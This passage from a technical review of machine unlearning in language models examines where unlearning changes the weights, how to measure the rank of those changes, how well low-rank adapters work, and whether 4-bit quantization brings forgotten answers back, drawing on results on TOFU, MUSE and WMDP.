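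The recovery score also tends to be too high for late layers. It measures the distance between all the logits, including those for tokens unrelated to the answer, and few changed layers remain after an intervention just before the output to alter its effect. Because the score covers all the logits, a score of 0.8 does not mean that the model recovered 80% of the answers.

The low score for value vectors is stronger evidence, but it comes from restoring only five layers at a time. If unlearning made small changes to the value vectors in all 32 layers, restoring any five might recover little. Restoring all the value vectors at once would show whether this happened, and would take one extra run.

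Hong and colleagues left the output matrix and the normalization layers out of the experiment because the original and unlearned versions had a cosine similarity above 0.999. This threshold is too loose to rule out a relevant change, since two matrices with a cosine similarity of 0.999 can differ by 4.5% of their norm. That is about 40 times the relative size estimated earlier for an NPO update on TOFU, which would give a cosine similarity above 0.999999. Hong and colleagues say it is unclear whether such small changes matter.

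### Later evidence on late layers

Kim and colleagues extended patching to a retrained model. They copied a single hidden state from a Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on all of TOFU into the retrained model at the point where it had to produce an answer token. This raised the retrained model's accuracy on those tokens from 61% to 100%.

A copy at the last layer is almost guaranteed to succeed because little computation remains after it. A more informative measure is the earliest layer from which the copy works at every later layer too. Kim and colleagues found that this layer lies at an intermediate depth and varies widely across inputs. The model is still computing the token before this layer, while the layers after it can decode the answer without having been trained on the forget set.

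This fits the 2024 finding that late layers control whether the model outputs an answer. It also suggests why changing those layers is a poor way to remove knowledge, since they act as a general-purpose decoder and receive the fact from earlier layers. However, the copied states came from a model before unlearning, so the experiment locates knowledge but doesn't show where NPO or gradient difference changes the weights.

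*One Modality to Forget Them All* unlearned harmful content in three vision-language models (LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and IDEFICS) by training rank-32 adapters. It measured the weight change in each layer by summing the norms of the adapter updates. Layers 24 to 31 received disproportionately large updates in all three models, whether the forget set consisted of text or image-text pairs.

The paper also compared the activations before and after unlearning using centered kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity measure that equals 1 when nothing has changed. CKA stayed near 1 through the early and middle layers and dropped sharply in the final ones.

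These results come from one training recipe, whose loss combined gradient ascent on harmful answers with ordinary training toward a fixed refusal. Learning to refuse may account for some of the change in the late layers. A control run with the refusal term alone would separate its effect from that of gradient ascent. The paper lists representation misdirection and preference optimization as methods that may behave differently. The models were also vision-language models trained through adapters, so the profile is weak evidence about full fine-tuning of a text-only model.

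In the same experiments, the layer profiles for text and image unlearning correlated at between 0.55 and 0.71, but the two kinds of unlearning did not transfer equally well. Text unlearning carried over to image attacks in all three models, with attack success below 5%. Image unlearning carried over poorly to text in two of them, with LLaVA still answering 40% of the harmful text prompts without a refusal and IDEFICS 32%. The paper concludes that the location of the updates cannot explain this difference. That is probably right, though a correlation of 0.55 to 0.71 leaves at least half of the variation between layers unexplained, and the profiles sum over modules, which hides any differences between modules.

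*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* points toward the other end of the network. It measured the effect of each layer during unlearning of 5% of the TOFU authors from Llama-2-7B. When a small step of plain gradient descent follows an unlearning loss $L$, the loss $R$ on some set of data changes by approximately

$$\Delta R \approx -\eta \sum_\ell \nabla_\ell R \cdot \nabla_\ell L$$

where η is the learning rate and the sum runs over layers. Each term is one layer's contribution. For both gradient ascent and NPO, the contributions were largest in layers 1 to 11 and much smaller in the middle and deep layers. Gradient ascent also had a large effect in the output matrix, which NPO did not.

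This measurement does not show that the early weights moved furthest. With gradient ascent, $L$ on the forget set is $-R$, so a layer's contribution to forgetting is the squared size of its gradient. But the experiments used AdamW, so a layer whose gradients are ten times as large as another's can still take steps of about the same size. With AdamW, a layer moves far when its gradients keep pointing the same way, which neither the gradient sizes nor the patching scores measure.

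Gradients in early layers and activations in late layers can both matter in the same model. A weight change in an early layer alters the hidden state, which alters the MLP coefficients in late layers and so changes the answer. The gradient measurement would detect the start of this chain, and the 2024 experiments the end.

These studies therefore show late-layer concentration only in particular settings. In two text models, the forgetting from DPO and gradient difference passed through late MLP activations. In adapters on three vision-language models, the weight changes themselves were largest in late layers. With RMU, the developer chooses where the changes go. The studies do not show where most of the weight change is after full fine-tuning with gradient ascent, gradient difference or NPO, so an auditor should measure where a given model changed rather than assume it was mostly in the late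 layers.

### What choosing layers costs and gains

If a few layers matter most, a developer could train only those, which would save computation and perhaps avoid damaging the rest of the model. But the developer could choose the wrong layers. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* ran RMU with its loss at layer 11, 22 or 33 of Llama-2-7B, counting 33 as the last point before the output matrix. Layer 22 worked best, but forgetting still reduced general ability by a similar amount.

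The tuned version of RMU, applied at layer 21, also removed much of the text the model was meant to keep. On the 10% split of TOFU, the paper scored how much of the original text the model still held, from 0 to 1. RMU lowered this score from 0.83 to 0.02 on the forget set, but also from 0.83 to 0.26 on the retain set. A reweighted form of gradient ascent with no layer restriction reached 0.03 on the forget set and kept 0.66 on the retain set, so picking a good layer did not make up for RMU's weaker loss.

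The number of layers also matters, at least for behavior that the model represents at many layers. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) tried to remove toxic language in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*. They trained a small classifier at each chosen layer to find the direction in the activations that marks toxic text, then fine-tuned the model to make its activations perpendicular to that direction. The directions at most pairs of layers had a cosine similarity below 0.5, so a change that works at one layer may not work at another.

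Atil and colleagues found that training one or two layers of Llama-3.1-8B left toxicity near its starting level. Groups of three or more did better on average, especially if they included middle and late layers. Groups of the same size gave very different results, so the choice of layers mattered nearly as much as the number. They ran this comparison only on Llama-3.1-8B, where their method worked best, and the training loss behaved differently by layer in the other three models. In Olmo3-7B, for example, the loss rose sharply in late layers while it fell elsewhere. An RMU-style loss reduced toxicity by only 2–3%, compared with 6–24% for the multi-layer method. RMU can suppress WMDP knowledge by training three adjacent layers, so a layer choice that works for facts may not work for toxicity.

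Two groups published automatic ways to choose layers in September 2026. Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026), in *Forgetting Only What Matters*, score each layer by

$$\text{Sig}(\ell) = \frac{\|\nabla_\ell L_{\text{forget}}\|}{\|\nabla_\ell L_{\text{retain}}\| + \varepsilon}$$

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. They train the highest-scoring layers, freeze the rest, and add one layer at a time if the model still reproduces too much of the forget set. The score uses only the sizes of the two gradients. A layer where they are equally large gets a score of about 1 whether they point the same way, in which case the losses interact strongly, or at right angles, in which case a small forgetting step hardly touches the retain set. The dot product from *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* would distinguish these cases.

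On TOFU with Llama-3.2-1B, the method lowered verbatim memorization from 58 to 12 on a 100-point scale and kept utility at the original model's level, while the rival methods all lost some utility. For Llama-2, Ranjan and colleagues report 20 minutes of training, compared with 4 hours for full gradient ascent. They also list only 7 million trainable weights, while one layer of Llama-2-7B has about 200 million. They must therefore have trained adapters or a small part of each layer, which explains some of the time saved.

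The paper's average scores on news articles and on the Harry Potter books are identical to two decimal places for all eight models and all four measures. Two unrelated datasets would almost never produce such a match, so the table probably contains an error. Someone else should reproduce the gains before an auditor relies on them.

*One Modality to Forget Them All* shows that training too few modules can leave unlearning incomplete. Its method, CrossInf, ranks each combination of layer and module by its estimated influence on the kind of input that unlearning did not cover, then trains only the top 10%, 30% or 50%. After image unlearning, LLaVA failed to refuse 21% of harmful image prompts when only the top 10% was trained, compared with 0.3% when everything was trained and 0% when the top 50% was trained. In IDEFICS, accuracy on ordinary image questions was 32% after training the top 30%,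 while training everything cut it from 24% to 12%.

The best share also changed with the test. The paper adopts 30% as its standard setting for InstructBLIP, but at that setting the model failed to refuse 64% of the time when an attacker wrote the harmful request inside an image, slightly more than the 58% after training everything. The paper's headline figure of 13.5% comes from the 10% setting. A safety classifier found no unsafe replies at either setting, but in the paper's human evaluation it missed 74% of the unsafe replies from unlearned models.

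Kim and colleagues choose the layer at which to apply the forget loss separately for each input. Their method, TULIP, applies the model's output matrix to the hidden state at every layer and finds the earliest layer from which the forget token stays the top prediction. Applying the loss there means the gradient reaches only that layer and those below it. When they used the same layer for all inputs, forgetting peaked near the second-to-last layer, but choosing a layer for each input worked better than the best fixed layer.

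They also added the per-input choice to four existing methods, keeping each method's own loss. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on the 5% split of TOFU, where SimNPO is a variant of NPO that needs no reference model:

| Method | Utility, usual layers | Utility, per-input layer | Forget quality, usual layers | Forget quality, per-input layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.859 | 0.945 | 0.394 | 0.545 |
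| RMU | 0.942 | 0.937 | 0.088 | 0.394 |
| SimNPO | 0.875 | 0.940 | 0.003 | 0.112 |
| Gradient difference | 0.797 | 0.944 | 0.0000000036 | 0.00012 |

The large utility gains for the three output-based losses support the idea that sparing the top layers protects general ability. The evidence on forgetting is weaker. Each figure comes from a single run, and NPO's gain of 0.15 is smaller than the 0.17 standard deviation the paper reports for NPO's forget quality over three runs. Gradient difference still fails the usual 0.05 threshold by a wide margin.

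Other evidence suggests that no single range of layers suits every example. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) traced which connections inside the original model produce each TOFU answer. Answers that were easy to unlearn depended on short pathways in the early and middle layers, while hard ones used longer pathways that ran close to the output. Averaged over four methods, unlearning scored 61 out of 100 on a forget set chosen to be easy, 58 on the standard set and 44 on a hard one. The score measures how far the model's output departs from the true answers, so it doesn't show whether the knowledge was removed or only suppressed. Still, an average profile over the whole forget set can hide examples that the method barely affected.

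It is unclear whether concentrating the update helps it survive quantization. Ranjan and colleagues argue that larger changes in fewer layers are harder for quantization to erase, but their method's memorization score still doubled from 12 to 24 at 4 bits, about the same final level as a rival method based on NPO. Kim and colleagues saw TULIP's forget quality fall from 0.89 to 0.30 at 4 bits and suspect that its update was too localized to survive such coarse quantization.

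## Measuring the rank of the change, and forgetting with low-rank adapters

The rank of an update is the number of independent directions it acts in, which its size and location don't show. A weight matrix turns an input vector into an output vector, and a low-rank update changes the output for only a few directions of input. An auditor can compute the rank from the difference between the original and unlearned weights, which also gives the update's size. Low-rank adapters cap the rank before training starts, and some researchers believe this cap makes unlearning safer.

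### Singular values, effective rank and stable rank

The singular value decomposition splits an update into pieces of rank 1:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$$

The $v_i$ are mutually perpendicular vectors of length 1, and so are the $u_i$. For an input along $v_i$, the update changes the output along $u_i$ by $\sigma_i$ times the input's length. The update therefore changes the output for any input of length 1 by at most $\sigma_1$, the largest singular value. The squares of the singular values add up to the update's squared Frobenius norm.

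The exact rank is the number of singular values above zero. It says little about a real checkpoint, because rounding makes nearly all of them slightly positive. Two other measures are more useful:

$$r_{95} = \min\Big\{k : \sum_{i \le k} \sigma_i^2 \ge 0.95\,\|\Delta W\|_F^2\Big\}, \qquad r_{\text{stable}} = \frac{\|\Delta W\|_F^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

The effective rank at a threshold of 95% and the stable rank, which needs no threshold, can differ a lot. If a 256 × 256 update has singular values 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/256, its effective rank is 12 and its stable rank is 1.6. Taking 95% of the plain sum of the singular values, instead of the sum of their squares, would give an effective rank of 189, so a report has to state which definition it uses.

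As an upper reference, a 256 × 256 matrix of independent random entries has an effective rank of about 156 and a stable rank of about 64 (calculated).

Rounding can make a low-rank update look like a high-rank one. Suppose a developer trains a rank-16 adapter on a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix, changes each weight by about 0.0001, and saves the merged weights in bf16. With typical weights of 0.02, the 16 singular values from the adapter are about 0.05 each, while those from rounding errors stay below about 0.003. This sharp drop after the sixteenth value is good evidence of an adapter. But the roughly 2,000 small values together hold about a tenth of the squared norm, so the effective rank at 95% is several hundred, while the stable rank is about 18. An auditor should check all the singular values before trusting either number.

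### Small and low-rank are separate properties

Two updates with a Frobenius norm of 1 are the same size by every norm-based measure in the earlier sections, but they can change the output by very different amounts. If one has rank 1, its only singular value is 1, and it changes the output by 1 for an input of length 1 along $v_1$. If the other is spread evenly over 1,000 directions, its singular values are all $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or about 0.032, so it changes the output by at most 0.032 for any input of length 1. The largest change from the rank-1 update is about 32 times as large.

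For a random input in 1,000 dimensions, the two updates change the output by the same root-mean-square amount. The rank-1 update has nearly all its effect on the few inputs that line up with it. That may suit unlearning, where the model's behavior should change only on the forget set.

This may help explain why random noise barely affected Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy in the test described earlier, while RMU lowered it. The noise moved each MLP matrix by about 17, and RMU moved its three matrices by about 15 each if it moved them equally. In a matrix of that shape, the largest singular value of the noise is about 0.4, while a rank-10 update of norm 15 would have singular values of nearly 5. This explanation assumes that RMU's update has a low rank, which would need to be measured.

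### Where the rank comes from

Suppose a layer computes $y = Wa$ for each token, where $a$ is the incoming activation, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $y$. Since $y_i = \sum_j W_{ij}a_j$, the derivative of the loss with respect to $W_{ij}$ is $g_i a_j$. The gradient for one token is therefore the outer product $g a^{\top}$, which has rank 1, and the gradient for a batch is a sum with one such term per token:

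$$\nabla_W L = \sum_t g_t a_t^{\top}$$

*RepSelect* (2026) proposes an unlearning method that filters both vectors and builds its weight update from this sum. The rank of the sum cannot exceed the number of tokens, so a batch of 32 answers with 50 tokens each allows a rank of up to 1,600. However, tokens with similar activations add little to the effective rank.

For a given model and batch, the choice of unlearning loss changes only the $g_t$. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) puts gradient ascent, NPO and RMU into a common form, in which each acts on the model's internal representations through a residual vector for each example. NPO's weight *w*, for instance, multiplies every $g_t$ in an answer by the same number. As the model forgets some answers, the sum becomes mainly terms from the others.

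Plain gradient descent would add these gradients up over the run. AdamW rescales every entry separately, which can raise the rank. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Unlearning*, show that AdamW without its running averages and weight decay simply takes the sign of each gradient entry. With a single token the rank stays at 1, because the signs of $g a^{\top}$ are the signs of $g$ times the signs of $a$. With two or more tokens it can grow:

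$$\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 3 & 1 \\ 3 & 1 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 & -3 \end{pmatrix} \;\rightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The left matrix has rank 2, since its middle row is the average of the other two, while the matrix of signs has rank 3. For an n × n matrix with the same sign pattern, taking the signs raises the rank from 2 to n. Most of the new directions have small singular values, though, and about nine directions hold 95% of the squared norm however large n is.

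Choi and colleagues also tried unlearning with high-rank updates. Their ideal update keeps the singular directions of each gradient but makes all the singular values equal. They approximated it with three existing optimizers. One of these, SOAP, matched or beat AdamW on TOFU for every combination of loss, model size and forget split in their main results. The largest gain was for gradient difference on the 3B model and the 10% split, where a combined score for forgetting, privacy and utility rose from 0.38 to 0.61, compared with 0.74 for a retrained model.

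So unlearning doesn't seem to need low-rank steps. But Choi and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each optimizer, and in that case SOAP's rate was four times AdamW's, so the size of the update may have changed along with its spectrum.

### What *Behemoth* measured

A search found no published singular-value spectra for NPO, gradient-difference or RMU updates in full-size language models. The closest measurements are in *Behemoth*, where Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) trained a model with 31 million parameters from scratch on invented facts. Each fact links a subject to an object through a relationship. There were 120,000 subjects with six relationships each, and 400 possible objects per relationship. The model has six blocks and a hidden width of 256, which they give as its full rank.

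Iofinova and Alistarh then fine-tuned the model to change some of its answers and decomposed the update to each matrix. They counted the directions needed to capture 95% of the update, but did not say whether they squared the singular values. They also made the same changes with adapters of ranks 32 to 128.

| Task | Effective rank after full fine-tuning | Effect of training fewer blocks | Adapter rank that worked |
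|---|---|---|---|
| Change one fact | Under 40 | Up to 27% higher | 32 |
| Change ten facts to the same new answer | Much higher | Lower, in some cases by a factor of 10 | 32 |
| Change ten facts to different answers | Much higher | Lower, in some cases by a factor of 10 | 64 |
| "Forget" a relationship by giving every subject the same answer | Much higher | Lower, in some cases by a factor of 10 | 128 or full fine-tuning |

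The increase and decrease in the third column are consistent, because the increase applies only to the single edit and the decrease to the three larger changes. Iofinova and Alistarh suggest that changes are small and compact with a few blocks, but with more blocks they can spread out and perhaps overfit the unrelated facts mixed into the training data.

The jump in rank between one fact and ten may also come from extra training steps. The training set for ten facts was ten single-fact sets joined together, and full fine-tuning made one pass over it, so the ten-fact edits presumably took about ten times as many steps. Extra steps can raise the rank even if the task doesn't require a higher rank.

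Iofinova and Alistarh conclude that the measured rank is a poor guide to choosing an adapter rank. Rank-32 adapters generally had to cover several blocks, while adapters of rank 64 or more did not. Full fine-tuning of a few blocks had given low-rank updates on the larger tasks, which suggested that a small adapter in those blocks would be enough.

This is less surprising given that the measurement describes only the update the optimizer found, and other updates of different rank can produce the same answers. The measurement also ignores the last 5% of the squared norm, which amounts to 22% of the norm itself and may matter for the answers. To find out how many directions the forgetting requires, an auditor can add only the k largest terms of each update to the original weights and ask the forget questions again, raising k until the forgetting returns.

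In a second experiment in *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh made two relationships match perfectly, so that anyone who knew one answer could infer the other, and then trained the model to forget only the first. With low-rank adapters, the model also lost much of the second relationship, though it lost less as the rank rose. Full fine-tuning left the second relationship almost intact, so it had changed the answers about the first while the information stayed in the model.

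That is some evidence that a low rank can make forgetting spread further, but the result also depended on which layers the adapters covered. Giving every subject the same answer is a different task from lowering an answer's probability with NPO or scrambling activations with RMU. The numbers in the table may not apply to those methods or to larger models.

### Adapters as a limit on unlearning

An adapter's update is the product BA (leaving out the scaling constant), so its rank cannot exceed the adapter's rank, r. If G is the gradient that full fine-tuning would use, one small gradient step on A and B changes the product by approximately

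$$-\eta\,\big(B B^{\top} G + G A^{\top} A\big)$$

Training usually starts with B at zero and A random, so the first step can use only r random input directions. *LUNE* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes adapter training as projecting the gradient onto a low-rank subspace, and argues that this largely preserves the directions outside it, which may hold unrelated abilities. But the subspace moves as A and B change during training, and the rank limit doesn't keep it away from directions the model needs for the retain set.

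LUNE trains adapters on false statements, such as "The capital of France is Lyon". Liu and colleagues tested ranks 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 on four benchmarks, three with Mistral-7B and one with Llama-2-7B. Forgetting and general ability both improved up to rank 16 and then leveled off, while ranks 2 and 4 did worse on both. Liu and colleagues recommend rank 8 or 16. However, their forgetting score counts any answer that leaves out the true fact as forgetting. The results therefore show what rank a model needs to learn a replacement answer, which may differ from the rank needed to remove the old one.

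Their other results suggest that the adapters themselves contributed little. Liu and colleagues also report results for an older method that, like LUNE, trains on wrong answers, both with full fine-tuning and with adapters. The four scores they give for the adapter version, one per benchmark, are all slightly worse than with full fine-tuning. On RWKU, for example, the adapter version suppressed 83.7% of the target answers, compared with 85.0% for full fine-tuning. They credit LUNE's advantage to its choice of modules, its training examples, early stopping and a search over ranks.

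In *BLADE*, Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026) make the stronger claim that a low rank prevents "catastrophic weight drift" even when the forgetting gradients are aggressive. Their method trains rank-16 adapters with a forget loss that stops once the model is uncertain enough about a token, and a constraint on the retain loss. When they replaced the adapters with full fine-tuning on the Harry Potter part of MUSE, the retain score fell from 0.658 to 0.306, and the score for remaining forget-set knowledge fell from 0.110 to 0.002.

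This comparison used one random seed and changed only one design choice at a time, so full fine-tuning presumably ran at learning rates chosen for adapters, which tolerate higher rates. The comparison was also between the models' answers, so it doesn't show how far the weights moved. Two other runs in the same table are evidence against the claim. Both kept the adapters, but the retain score fell to 0.060 when Toufikuzzaman and colleagues switched the forget loss to gradient ascent, and to 0.092 when they turned off the retain constraint instead.

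A rank limit doesn't limit size, because multiplying B by ten makes the update ten times larger and leaves its rank unchanged. Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Forgetting*, saw this happen when they ran gradient difference on the small language model Phi-1.5 with rank-4 adapters. The adapter weights kept growing, and the gradient norm reached about 100,000 within 1,000 steps. Their remedy applies a bounded function to each entry of the adapter product, either a hyperbolic tangent or a sine:

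$$\Delta W = \sin(\omega\,AB^{\top})$$

Here A and B are tall, thin matrices, and ω is a constant. The sine keeps every entry between −1 and 1. Because it acts on each entry separately, it can also raise the rank, much as AdamW does, and the rank grows with ω.

These are the results on the 10% split of TOFU, where Garg and colleagues took most of the baseline scores from other papers:

| Method | Weights trained | Forget quality | Utility |
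|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.52 |
| Gradient difference, full fine-tuning | 100% | 2.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.36 |
| Gradient difference, rank-4 adapter | 1.6% | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.28 |
| The same with tanh | 1.6% | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The same with sine | 1.6% | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| Entropy loss with a retain loss, rank-4 adapter | 1.6% | 0.79 | 0.52 |

The ordinary adapter did worse than full fine-tuning on both measures, so its low rank neither prevented damage nor improved forgetting. The sine version did far better, but it changed both the size limit and the rank, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Garg and colleagues report that the sine version stayed stable for adapter ranks from 4 to 32, though with the sine, the rank of the update can exceed the adapter rank.

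The last row suggests that the loss matters more than the adapter. The loss used there pushes the model toward equal probabilities for all tokens, which gives it a stopping point that gradient ascent lacks. With that loss, an ordinary rank-4 adapter passed the usual forget-quality threshold of 0.05 and kept the original model's utility. The paper's claim of a roughly thousandfold gain over the strongest baseline does not account for this row.

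Some developers instead choose adapters to keep quantization from undoing the unlearning. Adapters tolerate higher learning rates, which can produce weight changes large enough to survive rounding.

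## Testing whether quantization brings the answers back

Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits so that a model takes up less memory. A 7-billion-parameter model needs about 14 GB at 16 bits and about 4 GB at 4 bits. The 4-bit version fits on a laptop, so many people run open models only in that form. If an unlearned model gives the forgotten answers again at 4 bits, the unlearning has failed in ordinary use, without anyone attacking the model. The test involves no training, so an auditor can run it early.

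### The test and its controls

The simplest kind of quantization, round-to-nearest, splits a weight matrix into blocks and rounds every weight in a block to a multiple of a step s:

$$s = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}, \qquad Q(w) = s\cdot\text{round}\left(\frac{w}{s}\right)$$

Here N is the number of bits and the maximum is over the block. The step s is the block's largest weight divided by 8 at 4 bits and by 128 at 8 bits. Weights that round to the same multiple of s share a *bucket*.

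Rounding makes any model somewhat worse, so the unlearned model's 4-bit score means little by itself. The auditor should quantize the original, unlearned and retrained models with the same software and settings, and ask all three the forget and retain questions before and after. The quantized original shows how much of the forget-set knowledge survives rounding when nobody has tried to remove it. The quantized retrained model shows what a model scores without that knowledge. If o, u and r are the forget-set scores of the original, unlearned and retrained models at b bits, a useful summary is

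$$\text{recovery}_b = \frac{u_b - r_b}{o_b - r_b}$$

A value of 0 means the unlearned model does no better on the forget set than the retrained model, and 1 means it does as well as the original. The auditor compares the value at 4 bits with the value at full precision. For WMDP, chance accuracy can replace r.

A rise in the retain score after rounding is a separate warning sign. Rounding normally lowers the score, so a rise probably means that rounding has undone some of the damage that unlearning did.

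The auditor also has to produce these controls rather than copy them from a paper. At 4 bits, the original MUSE model for news articles had a verbatim score of 34.2 in Zhang and colleagues' experiments and 46.4 in Abitante and colleagues' experiments, although their full-precision scores were nearly the same (58.4 and 56.9). A 12-point difference between controls could change the verdict on an unlearned model.

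### What came back on MUSE

In October 2024, Zhang and colleagues ran this test on three versions each of gradient ascent and NPO: alone, with ordinary training on the retain set, and with a KL penalty. Earlier sections call gradient ascent with retain training "gradient difference". These are the results for the Harry Potter novels, on a scale of 0 to 100. The verbatim score measures how closely the model continues passages from the books.

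| Model | Verbatim: full, 8-bit, 4-bit | Forget questions: full, 4-bit | Retain questions: full, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8, 99.0, 85.3 | 59.4, 36.8 | 66.9, 50.5 |
| Retrained | 14.3, –, 13.6 | 28.9, 24.1 | 74.5, 62.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0, 0.0, 0.0 | 0.0, 0.0 | 0.0, 0.0 |
| Gradient difference | 0.0, 0.8, 17.9 | 2.9, 33.7 | 44.2, 51.9 |
| Gradient ascent with KL | 13.0, 12.4, 75.6 | 15.1, 34.6 | 33.7, 51.3 |
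| NPO | 0.0, 0.0, 7.0 | 0.0, 5.3 | 0.0, 17.8 |
| NPO with retain training | 0.4, 0.9, 66.0 | 13.4, 31.9 | 58.6, 53.2 |
| NPO with KL | 12.4, 11.7, 70.9 | 13.7, 34.2 | 35.1, 50.4 |

NPO with retain training is the clearest failure. At full precision it had almost stopped reproducing the books and still answered most of the retain questions it had answered before. At 4 bits its verbatim score rose from 0.4 to 66.0, a recovery of 73% by the formula above. Rounding to 8 bits barely changed the verbatim score of any unlearned model.

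An auditor needs more than one forget-set measure, as the results for gradient difference show. At 4 bits, its verbatim score was only slightly above the retrained model's, a recovery of 6%, but its recovery on the forget questions was 76%. The 76% figure is less precise because the quantized original and retrained models are only 12.7 points apart on those questions, so each point of error changes the recovery by about 8 percentage points.

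Plain gradient ascent kept every score at zero, but that model could not answer the retain questions either, so it says little about forgetting.

The earlier averages for methods with a retain term, 21% at full precision and 83% at 4 bits, have different denominators. The full-precision figure is relative to the original model at full precision, and the 4-bit figure is relative to the quantized original. For gradient ascent with KL on the books, Zhang and colleagues give 13% at full precision (13.0 out of 99.8) and 89% at 4 bits (75.6 out of 85.3).

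Changing the denominator is reasonable, because it asks how much of the knowledge that could survive rounding did return. But it doesn't mean that the quantized model knows 83% of what the original knew at full precision. Averaging the verbatim and question scores of the four methods over both MUSE datasets in this way gives 23% and 86%, close to the published figures. Using the full-precision original as the denominator throughout lowers the second number to 62%. Neither version subtracts what a retrained model would know. (The averages and the recovery percentages are calculated from the published scores.)

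Quantization methods more careful than plain rounding also brought the text back. Zhang and colleagues repeated the 4-bit test on the news articles with GPTQ and AWQ, which use a sample of ordinary text to reduce the damage from quantization. NPO with retain training had a verbatim score of 0.3 at full precision, 33.2 after plain rounding, 30.1 after GPTQ and 29.4 after AWQ. The sample text came from general sources, so neither method was calibrated to preserve the model's behavior on the forget set.

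They also tested knowledge from pretraining, using the RWKU benchmark's questions about famous people. The original model scored 76.4. Gradient ascent lowered this to 27.6, and 4-bit rounding raised it to 49.3. The score of a model trained to answer "I do not know" rose from 25.7 to 47.3 after rounding, while the NPO model's rose only from 36.1 to 42.7. Answers came back, but the RWKU comparison doesn't include a quantized version of the original model, so we can't tell what share of them did.

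*DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) found the same contrast between 4 and 8 bits on a newer model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It tested seven methods with TOFU, MUSE news and a set of biographies. Rounding to 8 bits was harmless, but rounding to 4 bits restored forgotten content even in models that had passed the tests at 16 bits.

### Do the weights fall back into the same buckets?

Zhang and colleagues explain the recovery by the small size of the weight changes. If unlearning moves a weight by much less than the step, the old and new values usually fall in the same bucket and round to the same number. The quantized unlearned model is then nearly identical to the quantized original, which still gives the answers. At 8 bits the buckets are 16 times narrower than at 4 bits, so more of the changes remain after rounding.

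They also say that a change must exceed the step to show up after rounding, which is too strict. A weight close to the edge of its bucket needs only a tiny push to cross it. If weights are spread evenly within their buckets, a change of size δ smaller than the step crosses an edge with probability

$$P(\text{cross}) = \frac{|\delta|}{s}$$

Suppose unlearning changes each weight by 0.00002, close to the sizes estimated earlier for NPO on TOFU, and the largest weight in a block is 0.06. The step is then 0.0075 at 4 bits and 0.00047 at 8 bits, so about 0.3% of the weights change buckets at 4 bits and about 4% at 8 bits. (All the figures in this example are calculated from assumed sizes, as are those in the next four paragraphs unless a source is named.)

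The 8-bit result is a problem for the explanation, because the forgetting survives even though about 96% of the weights keep their bucket at 8 bits too. *QUAIL* compared a Llama-2-7B before and after gradient difference on the news articles and found even more overlap. The average change was 0.00003 per weight, and 99.2% of the weights stayed in the same bucket on an 8-bit grid. When Zhang and colleagues ran the same method on the same benchmark, the verbatim score stayed at 0.0 at 8 bits.

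*QUAIL* also reports that over 99.9% of weights stayed in the same bucket at 4 bits, but its grid was unrealistically coarse. It used one grid for the whole model, with a step of 0.268, more than ten times a typical weight. At that step size, nearly all the weights would round to one or two values and the model would stop working. The paper's actual 4-bit models still answered questions because the software that produced them sets a separate step for each small block of weights.

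Counting the weights that cross also leaves out how far they move. A weight that crosses an edge jumps by a whole step, which is far more than unlearning moved it. On average, the two effects cancel:

$$\frac{|\delta|}{s} \times s = |\delta|$$

With evenly spread weights, rounding therefore preserves the average shift but concentrates it in a few weights, which make large jumps while the rest stay the same. In the example, the root-mean-square difference between the two quantized models would be about 0.0004 per weight at 4 bits, or 19 times the difference before rounding.

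### Does rounding noise drown out the update?

An alternative explanation is that the update survives but rounding adds errors that are too large for it. The rounding error of a weight has a standard deviation of $s/\sqrt{12}$, which is 0.0022 at 4 bits and 0.00014 at 8 bits in the example. Both are larger than the change of 0.00002, but a layer's output sums over thousands of weights. Changes that all pull the output the same way add up in proportion to the number of weights, while random errors add up only with its square root. For an output that sums over 4,096 inputs of equal size, this gives

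$$\frac{\text{shift}}{\text{noise}} = \frac{4096 \times 0.00002}{\sqrt{4096}\times s/\sqrt{12}} \approx 0.6 \text{ at 4 bits},\quad 9 \text{ at 8 bits}$$

The shift is well above the noise at 8 bits and below it at 4 bits, which matches the experiments. The calculation assumes a best case, since real updates don't push every weight in a helpful direction. It also suggests that recovery begins gradually around 5 or 6 bits, which an auditor could check.

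Random errors have no preference for the old answer, so the noise account has to explain why they would bring it back. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) offers a possible reason. It traces the failure to sharp directions specific to the forget set, meaning directions in which a small movement of the weights changes the forgetting a lot. If unlearning has left the model at the bottom of a narrow valley of its loss L, a movement in any direction leads back up. For independent errors with standard deviation σ, the average rise is approximately

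$$\mathbb{E}[L(\theta+\epsilon)] - L(\theta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma^2\,\text{tr}(H)$$

where H holds the second derivatives of the loss and its trace measures the total sharpness. Going from 8 to 4 bits makes σ 16 times as large and the rise 256 times as large, so a valley can be wide enough for 8-bit errors and much too narrow for 4-bit ones.

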